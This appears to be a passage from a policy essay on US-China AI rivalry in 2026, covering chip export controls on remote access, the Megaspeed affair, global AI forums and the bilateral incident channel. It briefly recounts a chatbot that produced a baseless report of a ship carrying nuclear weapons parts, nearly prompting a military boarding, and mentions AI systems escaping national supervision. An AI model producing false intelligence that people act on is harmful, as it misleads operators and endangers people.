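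A large amount means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 333 B200s. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, 760 chips as fast as the H100 would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a company renting less than the limit could not train a very large model quickly. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. This would work well for running a model but badly for training one, because training needs fast connections between chips.

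The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. The exemption gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a Malaysian cloud company in Malaysia. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

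The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing access to future chips. The public can comment until 19 January.

An exemption for recommendation systems, the software that picks videos and products for users, may be hard to police. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the largest in the world. A data centre could rent them thousands of chips for that purpose, and someone would have to check that the companies weren't also using the chips to train a language model.

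### The Megaspeed affair

Lawyers had long expected a rule on remote access, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the subject. A scandal probably explains why the rule came out in November.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence it had exported chips there illegally. In late October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang (no relation), and that American intelligence agencies had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security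 concerns* (2026). China denies trying to ensnare him, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets.

How long the government had known matters more for export policy. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Tang reports that Trump acknowledged the dispute and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

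Commerce then had to issue a rule that others had written. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

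The assets of Megaspeed, a chip rental company, grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, according to its accounts. That would buy at most 96,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, and fewer after paying for servers and buildings. Megaspeed could therefore have controlled computing power equal to as much as 6% of China's total at the start of 2026.

### Whether the controls slowed China

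The controls can't have slowed training much in their first year, because Chinese companies could still buy the H800, which was almost as good as the banned chip. Any serious effect dates from late 2023, and even then they could rent or smuggle the chips they couldn't buy. The best Chinese models are now about four to eight months behind the American ones, but they were also behind before the controls.

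Even without export controls, China would have less compute than the United States, because its companies invest less. JPMorganChase's estimates put American AI capital spending in 2025 at five times China's, while Epoch AI's figures put American compute at about seven times China's. In the earlier calculation of the American lead, a sevenfold compute advantage put China about 21 months behind if methods improve threefold a year, or ten months behind if they improve tenfold. With a fivefold advantage, China would be about 18 months behind at the slower rate of improvement and eight at the faster.

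By this crude comparison, export controls account for two to four months of China's lag, and lower spending accounts for the rest. The controls' effect may have been larger, because Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips, or smaller, because distillation lets a follower partly make up for a shortage of chips.

Smuggling makes the estimate even less certain. Scher and colleagues put the number of smuggled H100s between 100,000 and a million. Compared with a Chinese total of about 1.5 million, the low figure would make smuggling a minor source of compute, and the high figure would make it one of China's main sources. The low figure is probably too low if prosecutors are right about the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case, since that sum alone could pay for about 80,000 chips.

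Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He estimated a chance of 20% or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

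Chinese companies have paid to train models in other countries, and smugglers have risked prison to meet the demand for foreign chips. They would have little reason to do this if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful. Their actions are better evidence of a shortage than what companies say, because a company that has fallen behind has reason to blame a lack of chips, especially if it wants help from the state.

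Some critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive, and DeepSeek did build strong models with much less hardware than its American rivals. But DeepSeek would have done better with more chips, since efficient methods also work on large clusters. American companies can also use any method DeepSeek publishes. Scarcity probably made Chinese companies more efficient, but not enough to make up for all the compute they lost.

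Another objection, that the controls weaken American companies by cutting them off from the Chinese market, is hard to maintain now, though it looked plausible in 2025. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier, and forecasts $130 billion for the next quarter with nothing from China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Lost Chinese sales could matter more if American demand fell.

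### Whether they sped up China's own chipmaking

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and the controls gave private companies a reason to want one too. Before the controls, a Chinese AI company that bought Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's got a worse product and software that fewer engineers knew how to use. Once companies could lose access to Nvidia's chips at any time, Huawei became a reasonable choice.

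The results so far are mixed, with China becoming less dependent on American chips but falling further behind in the amount of compute it can make. Meituan's model of June 2026 shows that a Chinese company can train a capable model entirely on Chinese chips. But Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The analysis that Anthropic cites projects that Huawei's output will halve relative to Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027. Huawei's own output need not fall for this to happen, because Nvidia's is growing very fast.

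A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers and money to Huawei, while a ban on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory keeps Huawei from meeting all of their demand. If Washington let Nvidia sell chips freely to China and restricted only the machines and memory, Huawei would have fewer customers and the same trouble making chips. That is the best argument for the decision to allow H200 sales to China, but it assumes that Chinese companies would be allowed to buy the chips.

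Beijing's refusal of the H20 and H200 chips suggests that lifting the controls would no longer end China's drive for self-sufficiency, even if the controls helped speed it up.

### How China has hit back

China has answered with controls of its own on materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China banned sales of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration announced new limits on chipmaking tools and memory. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earths, though that was mainly a response to Trump's tariffs.

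The largest clash came in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one, which covered thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later, Beijing announced rare earth controls covering foreign-made products that contained even small amounts of Chinese material, in effect its own foreign direct product rule. Both governments backed down within weeks. The United States suspended its ownership rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China also suspended its October controls for a year.

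Rare earths give China a stronger means of retaliation than it had in 2022, because American car makers and arms manufacturers can't quickly replace them. Washington has to consider this before it tightens export controls. Trump's remark about a "blow up" suggests that fear of retaliation may already have delayed action against Megaspeed.

### Whether they made agreement harder

Chinese officials say the controls damage trust. The day after BIS issued the rule on remote access, the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to settle the matter by consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to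 advanced semiconductors* (2026). At the time, Trump was about to meet Xi for the third time that year, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

These complaints are at least partly sincere. A government that sees a rival trying to hold it back will doubt any proposal that would freeze the present gap, and Chinese commentators rejected Amodei's plan for that reason. Despite the complaints, Trump and Xi kept meeting throughout 2026 while most of the controls remained in force.

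The controls have also given the United States something to trade. In July 2025 it allowed H20 chip sales in exchange for rare earths, and that autumn it suspended its ownership rule for a year in exchange for a similar suspension of Chinese restrictions. In both deals it mostly gained relief from measures China had put in place, some of them in response to American restrictions. Neither government accepted limits on how it develops AI. Easing export controls can therefore secure a truce in a trade war, but nobody has yet tested whether it can secure limits on frontier AI.

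Washington would have to offer something Beijing wants. China has turned down the H20 and H200, so permission to buy older chips is worth little. Beijing may put more value on renting chips, which Chinese companies did until November, and on buying chipmaking tools, which China can't yet make well enough itself. The November rule lets officials approve individual data centres, so they could loosen access gradually and tighten it again if China broke a promise. But every licence would help Chinese companies train stronger models, and a government that had promised to win the race would find that hard to defend.

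Using export controls as a bargaining tool also conflicts with using them to slow China down. Slowing China requires rules that stay strict and predictable for years, while bargaining requires Washington to be willing to relax them and may lead it to delay enforcement when talks are going well. The policy on the H20 changed twice in four months and the sale of the H200 lasted less than a year, so Chinese companies had good reason to keep investing in Huawei's chips whatever Washington offered.

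The November rule could still help with an agreement. Suppliers have to find out who uses large overseas data centres, and exporters to American-owned companies in the five named countries have to report their shipments. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would need much the same information for its register of chips. For now, only the American government receives this information, and China has offered no comparable information about the chips it makes at home.

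## Whether multilateral forums have changed what states do

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI at four global summits, in two new UN bodies, and in organisations led by Europe, China and the United States. Most of what they have signed is voluntary. A voluntary text can still matter if it changes a government's incentives, and the models of racing suggest three ways a forum could do that:

- It could change what states know about each other, such as how capable a rival's models are.
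- It could change what they gain or lose by racing. Penalties would do this, and so would evidence that convinced a government that racing was more dangerous than it had thought.
- It could change what they expect their rivals to do.

In the worked example with *W* = 1 and *C* = 5, a government should pause if it puts its rival's chance of pausing above 38%. A forum that raised the government's estimate from 30% to 45% would change its decision, while one that raised it from 5% to 20% would build just as much trust without changing the decision. A lack of visible results therefore doesn't prove that a forum is useless. But crediting a forum with results requires evidence of conduct, such as a test, a law or a delayed release, and some reason to think that the conduct would not have happened without the forum.

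### Four summits

Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | United States | China | Most concrete result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | An international scientific report and the first safety institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Safety promises from 16 companies |
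| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | A $400 million fund for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Investment pledges and voluntary cooperation |

The United States and China have signed the same summit declaration only twice, and neither text required them to do anything.

The Seoul summit is the forum most likely to have changed behavior, though mostly that of companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below that level. By 2025 about a dozen companies had published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so it probably influenced their competitors more. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no government could punish one for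 ignoring them.

About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. Britain joined the United States in refusing, saying the text lacked practical detail about global governance and neglected national security. By the New Delhi summit, the main subject had changed from safety to adoption and economic development, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute praised India as the country that most confidently rejects the idea of a race between the United States and China.

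When the summits turned to how to spread AI, they became more useful to countries that want to use it. They became less useful for restraining a race, because delegates learn little about each other's training runs from such discussions.

### Shared tests and shared science

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such institutes, which runs joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. China is not a member. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, and assessed the hacking abilities of China's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

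States are actually doing this testing, and it changes what governments know. But in the Kimi assessment, two allies examined a rival's product, and Beijing learned nothing from it about unreleased American models. A treaty between the United States and China would need common testing methods, which the network is developing, and Chinese testers who trusted those methods.

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but their work has continued. The American one, now CAISI, agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It is unclear how much influence CAISI will keep, because Trump's June order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of early government access to frontier models and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative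 role. Security agencies may be less willing than CAISI to share their findings with other countries.

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which experts chosen partly by governments summarise the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. In a private discussion in July 2026, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, draw on the report. They also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law.

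If the participants are right, the report has influenced rules in both countries at little cost. But they spoke anonymously, and countries can share a list of risks without agreeing on how large those risks are. The same participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AGI. A government that fears catastrophe more needs less trust in its rival to agree to a pause, so a scientific report could make agreement much easier, but only if it changed leaders' minds about how large the harm would be.

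### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on how to govern it. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the vote was 117 to 2, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia. The panel includes two American and two Chinese experts.

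Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act, but may act too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

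The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That was probably wise for a panel that needs both American and Chinese readers, but it leaves the Dialogue with the hard task of working out which policies to recommend.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and growth.

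In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments also disagreed with one another about human rights. EJIL: Talk! reports that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, whereas the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Many delegations agreed that every country should have access to AI, but they said little about where states should deal with threats to peace and security, the subject that matters most to an AI race.

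In their summary, published in September, the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" of the priorities. The Assembly has not authorised a third Dialogue.

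A November vote suggested how hard this will be. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft, which excludes military uses, says that AI should not become the privilege of a few countries or companies. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the Russian state agency Sputnik that the full Assembly would consider it in December.

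The split may be narrower than the vote makes it look. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Many governments that voted no had supported the scientific panel in February. Still, a Russian resolution that most Western countries oppose will not make agreement in May any easier.

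None of this has changed a training run or a defence budget. The panel usefully gives governments without their own experts a common set of facts, but it relies on published evidence and has no power to inspect laboratories.

### A treaty without force and a new organisation in Shanghai

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, has produced the only international treaty devoted to AI and meant to bind its parties. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. China had not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and had only one, from the European Union in May 2026.

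Even in force, the treaty would do little about a race. Parties may exempt activities that protect national security, and each can choose how to deal with private companies. The European Union declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through its AI Act, which it had adopted before signing, so ratification changed little inside Europe. The United States signed under Biden, and the signature commits Trump to very little.

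China's main contribution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. No country had announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any G7 or EU country.

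WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, but it had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it that summer. Its priorities are training people in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

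None of WAICO's published priorities would require China to disclose or limit anything. This partly supports the speakers in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, who dismissed WAICO as mostly an exercise in optics. Those speakers also said it had no Western members and few African ones, but African states make up 13 of the 37 members on SESEC's list. WAICO's supplier-matching work could still help Chinese companies win customers. That might affect whose models the world uses, but it gives Beijing no reason to slow its AI development.

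### Why Washington says no

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argues that international bureaucracies would slow adoption, and that rules aimed at speculative risks protect established companies and shut poorer countries out of the AI economy. He thinks each country should govern AI for itself because countries have different needs. He also warns that fear could hold AI back, as it did nuclear power for decades, and that central control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny.

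When the United States voted against the UN panel, its diplomat Lauren Lovelace said AI governance was outside the UN's competence and that America would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members without enough transparency. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

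It is reasonable to worry about authoritarian influence, especially over a body that could decide what people may build or say, but the panel can't tell any government what to do, so this is a poor argument against it. Kratsios describes international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, and nearly all the bodies that exist in 2026 are closer to symbolic. His argument for local rules is stronger for schools and hospitals than for loss of control, since a system that escaped one country's supervision could do harm in any other.

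The United States also wants to sell its AI abroad. In the same speech, Kratsios announced loans, technical volunteers and a programme for foreign companies, all meant to help countries adopt American AI. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American infrastructure. Four months later, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models showed foreign customers that they did not control some of the AI they used.

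Despite this rejection, the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, which Brookings takes as a sign that the country may support voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 the United States also got 34 other countries to sign a joint statement in favour of AI growth. The administration is willing to work with many countries at once when the aim is to speed up AI.

### What forums can do without power

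Defenders of the forums say these meetings prepare governments for a time when governments are more willing to act. Hatz describes research on the period from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led serious people to consider handing it over to an international body. An AI disaster might create a similar opportunity. Governments would then need an agreed account of the science, officials who already knew one another, and tests that had already been tried, and they could hardly create all of these in a few weeks.

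The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* cites climate change and biodiversity as precedents, where scientific assessments with enough political support have helped bring about collective action. Tony Oweke, its author and a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that the bodies producing such assessments lose authority if they drift too far towards either politics or pure science.

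The preparation argument is persuasive but very hard to test before a crisis comes. The Baruch Plan also suggests that preparation may not be enough, because it was a detailed proposal, ready while agreement still seemed possible, and it failed anyway.

The evidence fits the views of the forums' critics better. The United States has rejected the idea of global rules, and China has supported forums that impose no requirements on its own frontier developers. Other countries can outvote both, but they can't make either one open a data centre to inspectors. Judged by the three tests, the forums have improved what governments know, mostly about AI in general and only a little about one another. There is no public sign that they have changed what Washington or Beijing expects the other to do.

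Consensus is also slow. UN members promised to create the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and will review that agreement in September 2027, using the "common understandings" as one input. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, as the panel found, it will grow 35- to 500-fold over those three years.

Rival blocs are a further danger. Tanner and colleagues report a fear that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, will harden the division between the two powers. So far, some countries have joined groups on both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both blocs, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's treaty and joined WAICO. Countries like these could one day carry ideas between the two sides, although they may simply want benefits from each.

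### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers can act without waiting for the United States and China, because they have money, customers and several of the companies that both countries' chip supply depends on.

According to Epoch AI, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. This share is nearly twice China's and a quarter of America's, but American companies own some of it, and no single government could direct the rest. The European Union's planned gigafactories are the largest attempt so far to pool compute.

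A shared frontier project would give its members a model that nobody else could cut off, but it might also make the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33% when there is full enmity between teams, the relative importance of capability (µ) is 2, and teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Middle powers could avoid adding to the race by using the project's computers to test other countries' models and do safety research instead.

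Because companies want to sell AI in rich countries, a group of those countries could demand outside testing or incident reports in return for access to their markets. The European Union already does some of this through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. The Act's obligations are firmer than any a summit has produced, because the European Union can fine companies that break them.

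Europe has been less firm elsewhere, and in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. A company or its government can also withhold a model. Many members of Pax Silica now want assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Countries that fear losing access are in a weak position to impose conditions on it. Some companies have started using Chinese models, alone or alongside American ones, which gives their governments an alternative but also another dependence.

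If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan acted together, they could use their positions in the chip supply chain to limit how quickly the United States and China add compute, which would directly change what a state gains by racing. No other group of middle powers has as much influence over frontier AI.

They have mostly used it on America's behalf. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union were among ten new partners that joined Pax Silica, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe wondered what the group had to offer, since it has no public plan and its first grants will be between $1 million and $50 million each.

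Using the same leverage against Washington would be much riskier, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence and ASML's machines contain American parts. A limit on new machines would also take a long time to work, because it would leave every existing factory and chip in use.

**Making a treaty.** Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal that Hatz reviews, members would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that stayed out. Critics object that a group of advanced states would deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that don't, as the nuclear regime did. The plan also needs either US participation or enough chipmaking countries willing to defy the United States.

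The closest thing to such an effort in 2026 was the September call for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China signed. The call showed support for a treaty but did not commit its signatories to one.

Earlier treaties made without the great powers have had mixed results. The United States never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines but largely stopped using them, partly because of the stigma. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has not led any nuclear-armed state to give up warheads. The strongest armies could do without landmines. A government that believes superintelligence will decide the balance of power would probably treat a ban on developing it much as the nuclear powers treated the 2017 treaty.

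A treaty among middle powers could still be useful if the United States and China later wanted limits of their own. By then, its members would have trained inspectors and tested their methods on one another's data centres. The United States and China might also each admit Swiss or Singaporean inspectors more readily than inspectors sent by the other.

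## What talks between Washington and Beijing have produced

The United States and China can make an agreement about AI without a forum, and their officials have discussed AI since 2024. They have agreed on a regular dialogue, a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and a sentence about nuclear weapons. The two governments describe some of these results differently.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

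Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and China's foreign ministry said its own had objected to American restrictions. Technology officials from the White House and State Department led the American side, while China's was led by the head of the foreign ministry's North American department, which suggests Beijing saw the meeting more as diplomacy than as a technical exchange. The two governments planned a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

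When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the commitment in their published accounts. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyse the radar data or draft the advice on which a leader relies. Neither country can check that the other is keeping to it, because that would mean inspecting the other's most secret computer systems. Both governments gave up very little by making it, since no leader wants to hand that decision to AI.

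### The route through trade talks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Their May meeting in Beijing led to a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. The most specific commitments on AI came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

By then finance and trade officials were handling the subject. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spent eight hours with China's vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations.

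One advantage of the change is that these officials have direct access to their leaders and have already made deals with each other. But they don't run either country's armed forces or AI testing. The two sides could also end up trading concessions on AI for concessions on soybeans and tariffs, although Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda. Excluding those controls made the talks easier to hold but left out China's main complaint.

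A writer for Huxiu suspects that a near miss at sea prompted the incident channel. On 18 September CNN reported that an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN cited four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

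The timing is weak evidence that the ship and the talks are connected. *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026) shows that China's foreign ministry was already answering questions about reports of an AI dialogue planned within weeks on 7 September, 11 days before CNN's story. American officials could have known about the ship since the spring, but neither government has linked it to the talks.

### Two texts from September

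Each government published its own account of the September agreement. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American one, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one in full.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
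| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows that the Chinese version may omit something the American version says the leaders agreed. Neither text defines an incident or mentions limits on developing AI.

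At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that the agreement looked closer to the American position than to the Chinese one. China had wanted broad rules, including ethical guidelines, while the United States preferred to talk about safety and alerts. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not say whether China's position had changed, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

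American officials also had reservations. Kratsios supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants a global framework and the United States rejects one, so a narrow bilateral channel may be the most both can accept for now.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the November meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September text had not mentioned testing.

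Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These commitments differ in scope, since the first would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might leave out everything smaller than an airstrike.

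Either version is broader than the Lima commitment, which covers only nuclear weapons. This time, however, China's account doesn't match. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military AI and presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint commitment. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the United States would find it hard to hold China to it until Beijing says so.

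Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the commitment would work. The cargo ship case shows why the details matter. People were involved throughout that operation, and most of them believed the chatbot. The boarding was stopped because an experienced analyst had the time and authority to doubt the report, so a commitment to involve a human would have changed nothing. A useful agreement would specify what the human has to check before approving an attack.

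It is also doubtful that the dialogue held its promised session. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in November. Two days before that meeting, the governments had announced no separate date, and neither Bessent's remarks afterwards nor China's account mentions a session. The leaders met for about an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), and also discussed trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan. If their conversation was the session, it would have left little time to compare methods of testing AI models.

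On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. If the dialogue takes place, it would be a natural place to work out what human control of nuclear weapons requires.

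### The incident channel and earlier hotlines

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was actually a teleprinter link, and written messages gave each side time to translate and think. In 1971 the two governments agreed on specific events they would report to each other, and they used the hotline for urgent messages.

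| | Who staffs it | What triggers a message | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Operators on duty day and night | The leaders decide | The leaders exchange written messages |
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | The hotline's operators | Events such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | The weapon's owner tries to make it harmless |
| US-China defence telephone link, 2008 | The two defence ministries | Either ministry decides | Nothing specific |
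| US-China AI incident channel, 2026 | Not announced | A "serious" incident, not defined | Not announced |

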